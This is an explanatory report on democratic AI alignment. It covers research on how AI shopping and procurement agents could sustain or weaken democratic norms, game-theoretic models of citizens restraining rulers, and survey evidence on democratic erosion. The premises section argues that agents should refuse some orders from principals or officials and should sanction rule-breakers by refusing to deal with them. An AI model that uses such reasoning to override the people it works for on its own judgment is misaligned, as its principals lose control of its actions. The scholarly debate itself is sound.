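# Democratic AI alignment: how AI agents could strengthen or weaken the norms that sustain democracy

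## What democratic AI alignment means

Democratic AI alignment is a young field of research that asks how to build AI systems fit to take part in a democracy. The term has more than one meaning. This report mainly uses it for the question of how AI agents, software that shops, hires, negotiates and answers letters on people's behalf, must behave if democracy is to survive their taking part in ordinary life. Most discussion of AI and democracy is about other topics. In January 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank, mapped work on AI and democracy and sorted it under elections, citizen deliberation, government services and social cohesion. A program that picks suppliers for a chain of shops doesn't fit neatly under any of those headings, but the people who began this line of research think democracy depends a good deal on how such programs behave.

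### Agents, principals and alignment

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a general instruction, plans how to carry it out, and acts over many steps without anyone dictating each one. For example, a program that compares toasters, chooses one, logs in to the shop and pays for it is an agent, while a chatbot that only recommends a toaster is not. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a system that has learned to produce text by training on vast amounts of it. The software around the model gives it information (web pages, emails, the user's instructions) and turns its output into actions, such as running code, filling in a form or sending a payment.

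The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. Lawyers and economists have long used the word this way, as when an estate agent acts for a seller, who is the principal. Shops now have to decide how responsible shoppers are for what their software agents buy. Before a partnership with Google's Gemini assistant, the American retailer Target changed its terms so that whatever an agent buys on a shopper's behalf counts as authorised by the shopper, according to Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents*. Under those terms, the principal pays for the agent's mistakes. American Express, by contrast, protects cardholders against some charges that result from an agent's error, as NDTV Profit's *Black Friday’s AI Paradox?* notes, while the electronics chain Best Buy leaves responsibility with the customer.

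Alignment means getting an AI system to behave as it should. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) distinguish a technical problem from a normative one. The technical problem is how to build a given set of constraints into a system so that they govern what it does. The normative problem is which constraints to build in. These can be legal and social as well as moral. For example, taking food from a supermarket's bin may be illegal even if it is morally harmless, and talking much too loudly in public may be unacceptable even though no law forbids it. An agent has to weigh all these considerations together and reach a single verdict about what to do.

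Two training methods come up often in discussions of alignment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict those choices, then adjusts the first so that its answers score well with the second. The constraints are implicit in many individual judgements. In constitutional AI, the developer states the constraints explicitly, as principles written in ordinary language. The model criticises, rewrites and ranks its own answers by these principles, and its rankings replace much of the human rating.

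Both methods address the technical problem of alignment, but neither settles the normative question of whose constraints an AI should follow. Steingrüber and Baum point out that ratings are not inherently democratic, even if collecting them from thousands of people looks a little like a vote, and that a constitution need not be written by experts. A company could take its ratings from specialists or from everyone the system affects, and either philosophers or the public could write the principles.

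### Democratic rules and democratic conduct

One thing people mean by democratic alignment is AI whose rules come out of a democratic procedure. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, use "democratic AI" in this way, for systems whose development, alignment and governance democratic processes have substantively influenced or directly controlled. What makes a process democratic, on the definition they adopt, is a kind of equality among the participants at an essential stage of the decision. One of their examples is Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project of the AI company Anthropic. A roughly representative group of Americans proposed and evaluated principles for a model to follow. Anthropic removed duplicates, edited the rest lightly and trained a research model on them, and one of the clauses later went into the training of a model that the company released.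 The public informed that decision; it did not control it. (Ovadya and colleagues have a scale for such differences, the Democracy Levels, which runs from a company deciding alone to a democratic system that also governs its own procedures.)

The other meaning of democratic AI alignment is AI that behaves in ways that keep a democracy working. This includes, for example, what an agent does when a supplier with a court judgment against the agent's own principal asks for payment. In *The Democratic Ontology Deficit*, Ceresa (2026) studies a related problem, how models represent the roles and responsibilities that democratic institutions depend on, and argues that alignment research has never treated this as a target. Newer alignment training in Meta's Llama 3 raised the paper's honesty measure from 0.707 to 0.905 but did not improve its measure of civic structure. If this result holds more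 widely, training a model to be honest will not by itself give it civic understanding.

Rules for AI agents can be made democratically and still lead to conduct that weakens democracy. For example, a perfectly fair citizens' assembly might decide that agents must always do as their users say, and agents that follow this rule would help a user dodge a court order. Agents can also support democracy when the public had no say in their rules, as when a company consults nobody but trains its agents to respect court orders.

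From here on, this report is mainly about how agents behave, but how their rules are made keeps coming up. If an agent gets its idea of a community's norms from its developer's beliefs, a few companies decide for everyone what it means to respect a court or a fair election. Steingrüber and Baum argue that this is hard to justify because reasonable people disagree deeply about what is right, so no developer can simply show that its constraints are the correct ones. They suggest that giving everyone affected a say might provide a political justification in place of the missing theoretical one, but they are not sure that it can. They lean towards a mixture of expert judgement and public input, with safeguards against monopoly. Behaviour and rule-making are also connected more directly, because democratic procedures produce much of what a well-behaved agent should respect, such as statutes and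 election results.

"Democratising AI" usually means making AI open and accessible, and Ovadya and colleagues distinguish this meaning from their own. A model that anybody can download may still follow rules that its maker wrote alone, and free access doesn't determine whether it will honour a judgment.

### Where the agenda came from

The work on agents' conduct took shape in a project of the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, with its senior AI adviser, the philosopher Seth Lazar. The institute defines "democratic freedoms" as, at a minimum, people's civil and political liberties under a democracy and a basic right to stable, working democratic institutions. In its *Call for Abstracts*, which had a September 2024 deadline, it asked among other things how agents might undermine the foundations of democracy, in what people know and in how they associate.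 It also invited the opposite view, that such fears are overblown because democracies have their own ways of absorbing new technology. Contributors met for a private workshop in November 2024 and a public symposium on 10 and 11 April 2025. One panel in the programme, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Freedoms*, started from the claim that language models will change society most through the software agents they make possible, and less through the content they generate.

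Richard Reisman, a writer on technology policy who took part in the symposium, reported that no single principle emerged from it. In *To Make Sure AI Advances Democracy, First Ask, ‘Who Does It Serve?’*, Reisman (2025) proposed his own, that people should have personal agents that are loyal to them first, even against corporate interests, because democracy is a human process that AI may assist but must never replace.

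Gillian Hadfield, a professor of government and policy at Johns Hopkins University, and Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took a different approach in their symposium paper. In the institute's announcement, *Knight Institute Symposium on AI and Democratic Freedoms*, the paper's title ended with the words "Aligning With User Preferences". When the institute published the finished essay in March 2026, the title no longer mentioned user preferences, and the three argued that aligning agents with them would not be enough.

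### The argument and its premises

The essay argues that a democracy is a normative social order as well as a constitution and elections. A normative social order is a stable pattern in which members of a group avoid, and punish, the same behaviours. It lasts because ordinary people mostly follow its rules and penalise those who don't, by criticising them, refusing to do business with them or voting them out. AI agents will soon handle much of the daily business in which people follow and enforce these rules. If agents ignore the rules, or follow them but overlook other people's breaches, everyone else has less reason to follow them, and democracy weakens even if no agent interferes with an election. Programming the rules in beforehand will not prevent this, because the rules change, conflict and leave gaps. Agents therefore need the ability to recognise a community's current norms, a disposition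 to follow them, and institutions under democratic control that they can consult in doubtful cases.

Taken apart, the argument has eight premises:

1. Everyday conduct and belief produce democratic norms. Laws bind only so far as people obey them, punish breaches and expect others to do likewise.
2. Ordinary citizens' part in this is large enough to matter. When a government oversteps its powers, a lot depends on whether employers, customers and voters go along.
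3. AI agents will replace people in many ordinary dealings, and their choices there will bear on democratic norms whether or not anyone intends it.
4. What agents do will change what people do. A firm that flouts court orders and finds that agents still buy from it has less reason to obey the next one.
5. Agents will sometimes have to refuse. Some orders, from a principal or from an official, cross a democratic limit, and a workforce that executes every order removes an obstacle to abuse.
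6. Instructions fixed in advance cannot do the job. Neither a principal's wishes nor a democratically chosen code will foresee every case.
7. Engineers can build agents with normative competence, the ability to work out from a community's reactions what it currently allows and punishes, and can also get them to comply when nobody would punish a breach.
8. Agents should join in the punishing, for example by refusing to deal with rule-breakers, and they will need new institutions to tell them what counts as a breach.

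Some of this is social theory, some is forecast and some is engineering, and a reader can accept part of it without the rest. If courts, police and elections provide nearly all the restraint on officials, and everyday disapproval provides very little, then agents could be indifferent to politics with little harm to democracy. The same is true if people would go on judging one another exactly as before, however their software behaves. A reader might also agree that agents should follow a community's rules but object to software that punishes people. The essay says agents should not act as citizens with political opinions of their own, so an agent that pressed suppliers to stop supporting a party would count as a failure.

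### How far agents already act for people

Of these claims, the forecast that agents will replace people in ordinary dealings is the easiest to check against current figures. Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) reports that the 2026 holiday season was the first in which widely available assistants could both find deals and complete purchases. Few people used them to buy, and agents bought only about $20 million of goods over the busiest shopping week of the year, according to The New York Times' *Who Used A.I. Agents to Shop Over Black Friday?* (2026). That sum understates the total because it covers only purchases through Link, the digital wallet of the payments company Stripe. Broader estimates are also small. A German market report, *KI-Agenten gehen einkaufen* (2026), cites the payments firm Adyen's figure of under 0.5% of transactions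 and the consultancy Bain's estimate of about 0.4% worldwide. It also reports that weekly agent spending through Link rose almost a hundredfold between early September and Black Friday, from a very low base.

Salesforce, a business-software company, predicted a much larger figure of $75.8 billion for online sales influenced by AI in the same week, but that includes sales to people who ask a chatbot for advice and then buy the product themselves, as most shoppers who use AI still do. Part of the reason is that many people are reluctant to let an agent buy for them. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) reports a survey by the identity-management company Okta in which 31% of consumers said they would be likely to let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it first, and 41% said they would not do it at all. They have some reason to be cautious. When Visa tested 22 models as shopping agents,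 about 43% of the runs failed, and in more than half of the failures the agent bought something that did not match the customer's stated requirements.

Business purchasing is closer to what Hadfield and her co-authors have in mind, since one of their main examples is an agent that selects suppliers for a large retailer. In April 2026 the finance-software company Ramp released agents that find vendors, review contract terms and handle compliance checks, according to PYMNTS's *Ramp Launches AI Agents to Automate Corporate Procurement* (2026). Among American firms with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 25% were using generative AI somewhere between ordering and payment, though not necessarily to choose suppliers. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reported that by July agents were negotiating supplier contracts and closing deals, while companies were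 still deciding how much authority to give them.

So far, the limits people set on agents mostly concern access and money. Amazon has blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, from its site. Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200. A spending cap doesn't control whom the agent buys from, or what it does when an official pressures it to drop a supplier.

### What an agent could follow

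For choices that price and budget leave open, there are three main candidates for what an agent should go by:

- **Individual preferences:** the agent does what its user wants, or what many users want once someone has combined their wishes (preference alignment).
- **The results of democratic processes:** the agent follows what legitimate collective procedures decide, and protects those procedures (process alignment).
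- **A community's living norms:** the agent works out from people's reactions what the community now allows and punishes, and keeps to that.

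## How everyday conduct and beliefs produce democratic norms

The claim that everyday conduct produces democratic norms starts from the observation that laws have to be carried out by people. Suppose a judge orders the police to release a man they are holding without charge. A clerk has to pass the order on, a guard has to unlock the cell, and the guard's superior has to refrain from firing the guard for it. If one of them refuses, another official has to discipline that person, and somebody else has to obey that official. Every further level of enforcement also depends on people who could do otherwise.

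### The state as a set of beliefs

The economist Kaushik Basu concluded in 2000 that "the state is nothing but a set of beliefs", a line that Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell take up in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. A prison guard, for example, unlocks a cell because he expects trouble if he doesn't. That trouble will come only if his superiors expect trouble of their own for letting the matter pass, and so on. Similarly, the economist Robert Sugden described law enforcement as a convention that officials follow because they expect other officials to follow it, and wrote that "respect for the law just is a social norm".

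Basu's phrase is too strong if taken literally, because states also have prisons, tanks and payrolls, and a soldier with a rifle can frighten people whatever anyone believes about the law. But the soldier has to decide to raise the rifle, and two countries with the same equipment can differ greatly in whether soldiers will fire on a crowd. The difference comes from what the soldiers expect of their officers and of one another.

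People can't turn anything they like into law by believing in it. A set of beliefs lasts only if it is self-fulfilling, meaning that when everybody holds it, each person does best by acting as the others expect. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing course alone. The same society can have several equilibria, some much worse than others, and much of the argument about democracy depends on this.

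Dragu and Polborn (2021) studied administrators whose government tells them to violate people's rights. Each administrator's choice depends on what they expect their colleagues to do. Human rights laws can help even if no court applies them. If the laws specify which government actions are legitimate, and everyone knows that everyone else knows roughly what they contain, administrators can form the same expectations about who will go along with an order. On this account, publicising the laws can itself improve a government's compliance with them.

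Private citizens are in a similar position. Hadfield and her co-authors imagine a government that presses private employers to fire workers who oppose its decrees, which the legislature has never endorsed. An employer could sue, but that is slow and expensive, and the outcome is uncertain if courts and prosecutors have stopped doing their jobs. An employer is more likely to resist anyway if it expects other employers to approve.

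### A ruler and two groups of citizens

The best-known model of this problem comes from the political scientist Barry Weingast. His *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) treats the protection of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. In his model, officials respect limits on their power when doing so is in their own interest, which depends on what citizens will do together if officials overstep.

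Two economists who ran a version of the game in a laboratory, Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, gave it definite payoffs. A ruler moves first and can respect both groups of citizens, rob both, or rob one and share some of the proceeds with the other. The two groups, A and B, then decide at the same moment whether to challenge the ruler. A challenge costs a group 1 whether or not it works, and it works only if both groups take part. Robbing a group takes 6 from it but brings the ruler only 3, because half of what the ruler seizes goes to waste. The table gives the payoffs in the order ruler, A, B. (Robbing B and paying A is the mirror image of the last row.)

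| The ruler's move | Neither challenges | Only A challenges | Only B challenges | Both challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect both | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Rob both | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Rob A and pay B | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |

If the last row is set aside for now, the ruler can only respect both groups or rob both. If A expects B to resist a robbery, A should resist too, because it gets 7 instead of 2. If A expects B to stay quiet, A should also stay quiet, because resisting alone would leave it with 1 instead of 2. B reasons the same way, so there are two stable outcomes. In one, each group expects the other to resist, the ruler foresees getting nothing from a robbery, and everyone's rights are safe. In the other, each expects the other to give in, and the ruler robs both indefinitely. The same citizens, with the same wishes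 and the same ruler, can end up in either outcome depending on what the groups expect of each other. With these payoffs, a group does better by resisting as soon as it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that the other will.

Rulers often have the subtler option of robbing one group and buying off the other. In the last row, B gets 9 by staying quiet and 7 by joining A in a successful challenge. A foresees that B will stay quiet and does the same, so the ruler takes 8, more than the 6 that restraint would bring. With this option, a single round of the game has no equilibrium in which the ruler respects both groups.

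In Weingast's solution, rulers and citizens interact repeatedly. Suppose each group defends the other as long as the other has never failed to defend it. B can still take its 9 today, but A will not help B tomorrow, the ruler can then safely rob both, and B will get 2 in every later round instead of 8. B would gain 2 once and lose 6 in each later round, which leaves it worse off if it values the next round at more than a quarter of the present one. A's rights can therefore be secure even if B cares nothing about A, provided B expects A to stop helping after B fails to defend it.

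For this to work, A and B have to agree on what counts as robbery. B may sincerely believe that A is only paying its fair share of tax, and A may not realise that B thinks so. A constitution can help by settling in advance which acts both groups will treat as a violation. In a later restatement, *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, Weingast (2005) observes that constitutions often come out of crises. One of the main examples is England's Glorious Revolution of 1688–89. The crown had moved against the Whigs while the Tories looked on. When James II turned on the Tories as well, the two parties joined to remove him and listed in a Declaration of Rights the things a monarch must not do.

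The American election of 1800 is a case of people punishing their own side. In a passage from Weingast that the economics site Econlib quotes, enough Federalist voters agreed with Thomas Jefferson that the Federalists were using their powers illegitimately to vote out John Adams, the president from their own party. These voters were in B's position and resisted anyway. (How often voters do this is a separate question, and an empirical one.)

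Cason and Mui's experiment gives some idea of how hard it is to deter a ruler from robbing people. Participants played for real money, and when the experimenters put them in new groups every round, the player in the ruler's role robbed somebody 92.5% of the time. Keeping the same three people together for an unpredictable number of rounds, which should help according to Weingast, reduced this only to 87.9%. One reason is that players in the ruler's role remembered which beneficiaries had sided with a victim and went after them. Beneficiaries resisted more often when the experimenters hid which of them had done so.

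Communication helped much more. Before deciding, the two citizens could privately send each other a non-binding message about what they meant to do. In the repeated version, this reduced the rate of abuse to 53.2% and raised the share of divide-and-rule attempts that the pair defeated from 9.5% to 26.9%. When both the victim and the beneficiary signalled that they would resist, they defeated the ruler in 91 of 140 cases. When only the victim did, they succeeded in 7 of 263.

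Groups playing under the same rules also had very different outcomes. In the six sessions that combined repetition with messages, abuse occurred in anywhere from 15% to 81% of rounds. This is roughly what one would expect if beliefs select among several equilibria, but each session had only a handful of rulers, so some of the variation may reflect who happened to get the role. A three-person game with fixed payoffs is also much simpler than a country's politics. Still, the experiment fits the claim that rights depend on what people can count on from one another, and it is evidence against the idea that citizens will learn to cooperate just by interacting for long enough.

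### Solving punishment first

In the laboratory everyone can see when the ruler has robbed somebody, but outside it people disagree about what counts as a wrong. Hadfield and Weingast start from this disagreement. They ask why ordinary people punish, and how they come to punish the same things, whereas most theories of norms try to explain why people comply. If a community solves those two problems, people will comply, because they avoid what their neighbours reliably punish.

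Third-party punishment is a penalty that someone other than the victim imposes on a rule-breaker. It need not be violent or official, and it includes criticism, mockery, refusing to deal with someone and excluding them from a group. Victims who take revenge act on their own sense of having been wronged, whereas third parties apply a standard they share with others. Hadfield and her co-authors also count retaliation by the victim as third-party punishment if the community tolerates it only when the shared standard justifies it.

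A classification institution supplies the shared standard by sorting behaviour into punishable and not punishable. It may be a court, a legislature, a merchants' guild, a village elder or simply custom, which an outsider could learn only by watching what people do and what they get away with. Enforcement is a separate function, which the institution may have no power to perform. Ancient Athens had law without any specialised enforcement agency, and *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) gives medieval Iceland and gold-rush California as further examples of legal order without central enforcement.

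To show how this can work, they use a model with one seller and two buyers. Every round, each buyer may pay the seller in advance for a delivery. Sometimes the seller has a chance to save money in a way that one buyer would regard as cheating. Each buyer's idea of cheating is private, so neither the seller nor the other buyer can work it out. There are no police, so a buyer can only respond by refusing to buy in the next round, which deters the seller only if both buyers refuse.

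In an invented example, the goods are worth 10 to a buyer, the price is 6, and a proper delivery costs the seller 3. Money next round is worth nine-tenths of money now. In any round, there is a 20% chance that the seller will be able to cheat a given buyer, and a cheated buyer gets nothing of value. Cheating saves the seller 3, so it pays if the seller loses one customer for the next round, which costs 2.7 in present terms, but not if the seller loses both, which costs 5.4.

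A buyer can gain by joining a boycott over a wrong done to somebody else. Suppose a buyer pays 6 for a good worth 10 but has a 20% chance of being cheated and getting nothing. A purchase is then worth 2 on average, which the buyer gives up by boycotting for one round. Suppose also that a guild court announces what counts as cheating, and that it agrees with the buyer's private view half the time. If boycotts deter the seller from whatever the court condemns, the buyer's risk of being cheated falls from 20% to 10%. That is worth 1 in every later round, or 9 in total at present value. On these numbers the buyer would take part even if the court agreed with the buyer in only one case out of nine. The threshold is higher if the buyer doubts that the other buyer will join in.

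The buyers can disagree about right and wrong and still support a common standard, as long as each finds that it protects what he or she cares about often enough to be worth the effort. People won't take on the burden of enforcing a standard that hardly ever protects them, so not every set of rules can win this kind of support. Hadfield and Weingast even suggest that the rule of law is unlikely to be feasible where a state agency does all the enforcing. This is only a suggestion, because a model in which two customers can deter a seller is little evidence of what a police force can or can't do.

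### Why the standard has to be shared, stable and clear

Suppose one buyer follows the guild court and another follows the bishop, and the court and the bishop disagree about late deliveries. When a delivery comes late, only one buyer boycotts the seller, and a single boycott deters nobody. Buyers therefore need to share a single classification, at least for the conduct it covers. Smaller groups can still have their own rules. An American church may shun a member for immodest dress, but it may not beat children, and the federal constitution determines which matters the church can decide for itself.

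Disagreement about whether a seller did wrong also makes it harder for buyers to tell whether others still support the system. If everyone knows that the seller did wrong, a buyer who keeps buying from them has plainly given up on the system. If the case is open to argument, that buyer may have read the rule differently, and other buyers can't tell which explanation is right. They may then give up on a system that everyone still supports, or keep trusting one that has lost that support.

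The other qualities matter to a buyer who is deciding whether to give something up for a boycott today. The benefit lies entirely in the future, so the rules must be stable enough to still apply then. They must be general, so that buyers can work out from them and from past decisions how the institution would judge a situation no lawmaker has thought of. They must be clear, because each buyer needs not only to understand them but also to be confident that the other buyer and the seller understand them in the same way and are equally confident about everybody else. They must also be neutral, because nobody can predict a ruling from the rules if it depends on who the judge's friends are.

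Hadfield and Weingast add openness to this list. People know things about their own circumstances that no institution could know beforehand, so they will trust an institution more if it lets them present evidence and argue their case.

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller had already proposed much the same list in 1964, arguing that rules must be general, public, stable, clear and consistent, among other things, to count as law at all. Hadfield and Weingast explain these qualities by what ordinary people need to enforce rules together, without assuming that anyone values fairness for its own sake. This part of the theory is less secure than the rest. The formal proof, which concerns two buyers and one seller, shows that a clear and unique classification is enough to sustain order, but not that order collapses without one. How much ambiguity a real community can tolerate is a matter of conjecture,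 and most legal systems evidently contain quite a lot of it.

### Why anyone bears the cost of punishing

Punishment has a free-rider problem, so it isn't obvious why anyone would punish a cheater. A customer who stops buying from a cheating shop goes to some trouble, but if the shop reforms, everyone benefits, including the customers who did nothing.

One explanation for why people punish wrongdoers is that they like to see them suffer. In laboratory games in many different societies, participants have paid to reduce the earnings of people who behaved unfairly, even when they stood to gain nothing from it. A second explanation is that punishing is itself a norm. People who keep dealing with a known cheat may lose the goodwill of their neighbours too, and fear of this keeps everyone taking part. Hadfield and Weingast's own explanation is that punishing is a signal. In their model, a buyer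 who skips a justified boycott reveals that he or she no longer thinks the system worth supporting. The other buyer then gives up on it too, and the seller goes back to cheating. Buyers take part to prevent this.

The signalling account works well for two buyers, because the boycott needs both of them. It is less convincing for a city of a million people, where nobody will notice if one person doesn't join and no system will fall as a result. There the other two motives probably explain more of why people take part. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Hadfield and her co-authors list all three possibilities and treat the question as open in the behavioural sciences.

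Small societies show one way to reduce the burden on people who enforce norms. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner analysed 308 conversations among the Ju/'hoansi, a people of north-eastern Namibia who traditionally lived by hunting and gathering. They mostly dealt with misconduct in conversation, through mockery, put-downs, pantomime and complaint, and rarely used violence. Several people usually joined in, so no single critic had to take on the offender alone. In the same conversation, they decided whether the behaviour was wrong and punished it. Anthropologists widely agree that such bands disapprove of "big-man" behaviour, meaning attempts to dominate the rest. People were limiting one another's power by everyday means long before there were written constitutions. In a survey of small autonomous communities, Christopher Boehm found people checking would-be dominators through ridicule, disobedience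 and, as a last resort, killing.

This becomes harder as groups grow, because there are more strangers, more kinds of work and more honest disagreements about what is acceptable, and gossip can no longer settle every disagreement. Hadfield describes the result as a demand for law, meaning a demand for an identifiable body that can resolve doubtful cases.

### The objection about self-interest

A natural objection is that real people are nothing like these buyers, who care only about their own profits and have no feelings about each other. Much research finds that many people obey the law because they think it is right or because they think the authorities have treated them fairly. If citizens are already decent, a theory that derives democratic norms from selfish calculation may describe a calculation that people don't make.

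Hadfield and Weingast don't deny that people have such motives, but they argue that assuming them leaves out what needs explaining. If people were naturally inclined to obey the law, it would be hard to explain why the rule of law is secure in some countries and absent in others, or why two decades of foreign aid projects that set up courts and trained judges largely failed to establish it. An account that starts with law-abiding people also can't explain how people become law-abiding. Starting with selfish people is a harder test, because if they can sustain a legal order, decent people presumably can too, though perhaps by different means.

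The other part of the reply is that Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell chose this framework because it presumes only that agents are rational maximisers, with no uniquely human attributes, so in principle it can include software. This is an advantage, but it makes the open question of why people punish more pressing. If people punish mainly because wrongdoing makes them angry, then software that feels no anger will not punish unless someone builds it to. If they punish to keep up a system that benefits them, an agent might do so for similar reasons, provided that it, or its principal, has a stake in the system. The essay doesn't rely only on fear of punishment, since it also draws on Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", an imagined observer who blames wrongdoing that nobody else has noticed.

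A reviewer on the political-theory blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2014) was skeptical that searching for foundations in individual choice is useful, while accepting that "rule of law" had become a muddled term and that powerful organisations were spending money on remedies they didn't understand. One can share that doubt and still accept the more modest point that laws depend on what people expect of one another.

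### What makes such an order democratic

The model so far also allows some very undemocratic orders, because the common standard has to satisfy only the people needed to carry out the punishment. Suppose there is a third buyer, a peasant, and a boycott by the other two, both aristocrats, is enough to ruin the seller. The aristocrats can then sustain stable, clear and general rules under which cheating a peasant is not an offence.

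Everyday enforcement will uphold whatever standard people share, good or bad. For example, after the United States Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, white Citizens' Councils across the American South organised employers to sack people who supported integration, and lenders to refuse them credit. This was the kind of decentralised third-party punishment the theory describes. It was effective, and its purpose was to keep Black Americans from being treated as equals.

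Hadfield and her co-authors add two conditions for a democratic order. The classification institution that stands above the others must reflect basic democratic values, such as the equal worth and dignity of every member. It must also be open and responsive to the members, in the sense that they ultimately shape or control it. For Hadfield and her co-authors, the core of democracy is the power of the people, acting together, to change their classification institutions or build new ones. They treat equal worth as part of what "democratic" means and don't derive it from the game theory, so their account doesn't explain why people should count as equals.

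The power to reshape institutions depends partly on everyday conduct and beliefs. The political scientist David Stasavage has traced government by consent through thousands of years, in ancient Mesopotamia, precolonial Central Africa and the indigenous councils of North America. Rulers in these places often had little means of forcing anyone, so they had to ask. People who disliked a decision could refuse to cooperate, or leave. Modern states are much stronger, and citizens control them mainly by choosing who holds office and holding officeholders to the law. A legal order also lets a community change its rules deliberately while remaining stable. American law once did not require drivers to wear seat belts or businesses to serve customers of every race. Legislatures changed both rules, and after a period of adjustment, which was long and violent in the case of race, most people came to follow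 the new rules and expect others to.

The idea that democracy rests on citizens' habits is much older than game theory. Alexis de Tocqueville, the French aristocrat who toured the United States in 1831 and 1832, thought that Americans owed their republic more to their *mœurs*, the habits and opinions they brought to public life, than to their laws, and more to their laws than to geography. He was struck by how readily they formed associations to deal with problems that a Frenchman would have left to the government. In *The Civic Culture* (1963), the political scientists Gabriel Almond and Sidney Verba tried to measure such habits by surveying roughly a thousand people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, West Germany, Italy and Mexico). They concluded that stable democracy goes with a mixed culture, in which citizens believe they can influence the government but don't constantly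 try to.

The philosopher Brian Barry objected in 1970 that responsive government might produce confident citizens, rather than the reverse, since people who have lived under such a government have good reason to think they can influence it. Weingast's game suggests why cause and effect are hard to separate here. In one equilibrium, citizens resist abuses because they expect others to support them, and rulers hold back because they expect resistance. Confident citizens and restrained governments will therefore tend to occur together, whichever came first, and a survey that finds both in the same country cannot show how much of the restraint citizens caused.

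## Whether ordinary citizens hold democracy up

One way to test whether citizens restrain governments, or just happen to live under restrained ones, is to look at countries where that restraint failed and check whether the citizens had changed first. The political scientist Larry Bartels did this for Europe in *Democracy Erodes from the Top* (2023). He found that public opinion had hardly changed and that politicians did the damage. This is a problem for the argument about AI agents, because its first two premises give ordinary people a large part in producing democratic norms.

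### Erosion from the top

Bartels's 2022 chapter uses 354,829 survey interviews conducted across Europe between 2002 and 2019. Over those years, political trust fell by 0.05 points on a ten-point scale, too little to distinguish from no change, and attitudes to immigration became slightly warmer. Meanwhile, Hungary's score for liberal democracy fell from 0.782 in 2009 to 0.370 in 2019, and Poland's fell from 0.811 in 2014 to 0.533 in 2019. These scores, which run from 0 to 1, come from V-Dem, a research project that asks country experts to rate political systems.

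According to Bartels (2025) in *The populist phantom*, Hungarians voted in 2010 to get rid of a government discredited by years of scandal. Support for Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, was unrelated at that point to hostility to immigrants or distrust of politicians. Fidesz took 53% of the vote and two-thirds of the seats. Orbán then used the majority to change the electoral system and rein in the media and the civil service, which Hungarians had not voted for. In Poland, the Law and Justice party campaigned in 2015 on child benefits and tax breaks, and began packing the courts with loyalists only after winning.

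Carothers and Hartnett (2025), in *Beyond Performance*, see the same pattern in Turkey, Bangladesh and Israel, where the leaders were well-known politicians, not outsiders running against the system. They also doubt that voters turn against democracy when it fails to deliver prosperity. Between 2020 and 2024, income per head grew faster in the United States than in Australia, Canada, New Zealand or Britain, but only the United States had serious democratic trouble.

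Citizens did little to stop any of this. Hungarians became more satisfied with their economy, their government and even how their democracy worked while it was deteriorating. Bartels cites Nancy Bermeo's study of democratic breakdowns in twentieth-century Europe and Latin America, which found that ordinary people generally did not mobilise for dictators or promptly against them.

In *How Democracies Die* (2018), the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt argue that democracy depends on unwritten norms, but the two they consider essential are norms for politicians. Their article "The Crisis of American Democracy" (*American Educator*, 2020) defines mutual toleration as accepting that one's rivals are loyal citizens with an equal right to govern, and forbearance as not using a legal power to the full. Forbearance stops an American president whose party controls Congress from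 enlarging the Supreme Court and filling the new seats with allies, which would be legal. From 1866, every president with a vacancy on the Court to fill before the election of a successor was able to fill it, until the Senate, without breaking any law, refused even to consider Barack Obama's nominee Merrick Garland.

The norms Levitsky and Ziblatt describe also form a normative social order, but its members are a few hundred people in a capital city. If these are the norms that sustain democracy, it may not matter much how a shopkeeper or a purchasing manager behaves.

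### What voters forgive

Ordinary citizens can vote out politicians who break the rules. Bartels studied how Republican members of Congress who had supported or condoned the effort to overturn the 2020 presidential election fared in 2022. In contested general elections, they did about as well as Republicans who had not, and they were much less likely to lose a primary, the vote in which a party picks its candidate.

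Election results have many causes, so Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, ran an experiment. In August and September 2018 they showed 1,691 American voters 16 contests, each between two invented candidates for a state legislature. Every candidate had a randomly chosen age, sex, race, profession, party and pair of policies. In some contests one candidate had also taken an undemocratic position, such as telling a governor of the same party to ignore rulings by judges appointed by the other party. Because these positions were assigned at random, any difference in votes between contests with and without one is the penalty for holding it.

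| Type of contest or electorate | Share of the vote the undemocratic candidate loses |
|---|---|
| All contests | 11.7 points |
| Only the mixes of party and policy common in real elections | 3.5 points |
| Two candidates of the same party | 13.3 points |
| Candidates of different parties | 10.4 points |
| Simulated electorate of policy centrists | 12.9 points |
| Simulated electorate of policy extremists | 3.0 points (not clearly different from zero) |

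Party loyalty accounts for much of the leniency. When neither candidate had taken an undemocratic position, 63.1% of respondents chose their own party's candidate. When only their own candidate had taken one, 54.8% still did, which means the candidate lost 13.1% of the original supporters. One to three weeks earlier, the great majority of the same respondents had correctly rated these positions as undemocratic, so ignorance doesn't explain their loyalty. They also punished candidates more severely for extramarital affairs and for underpaying tax than for undemocratic positions.

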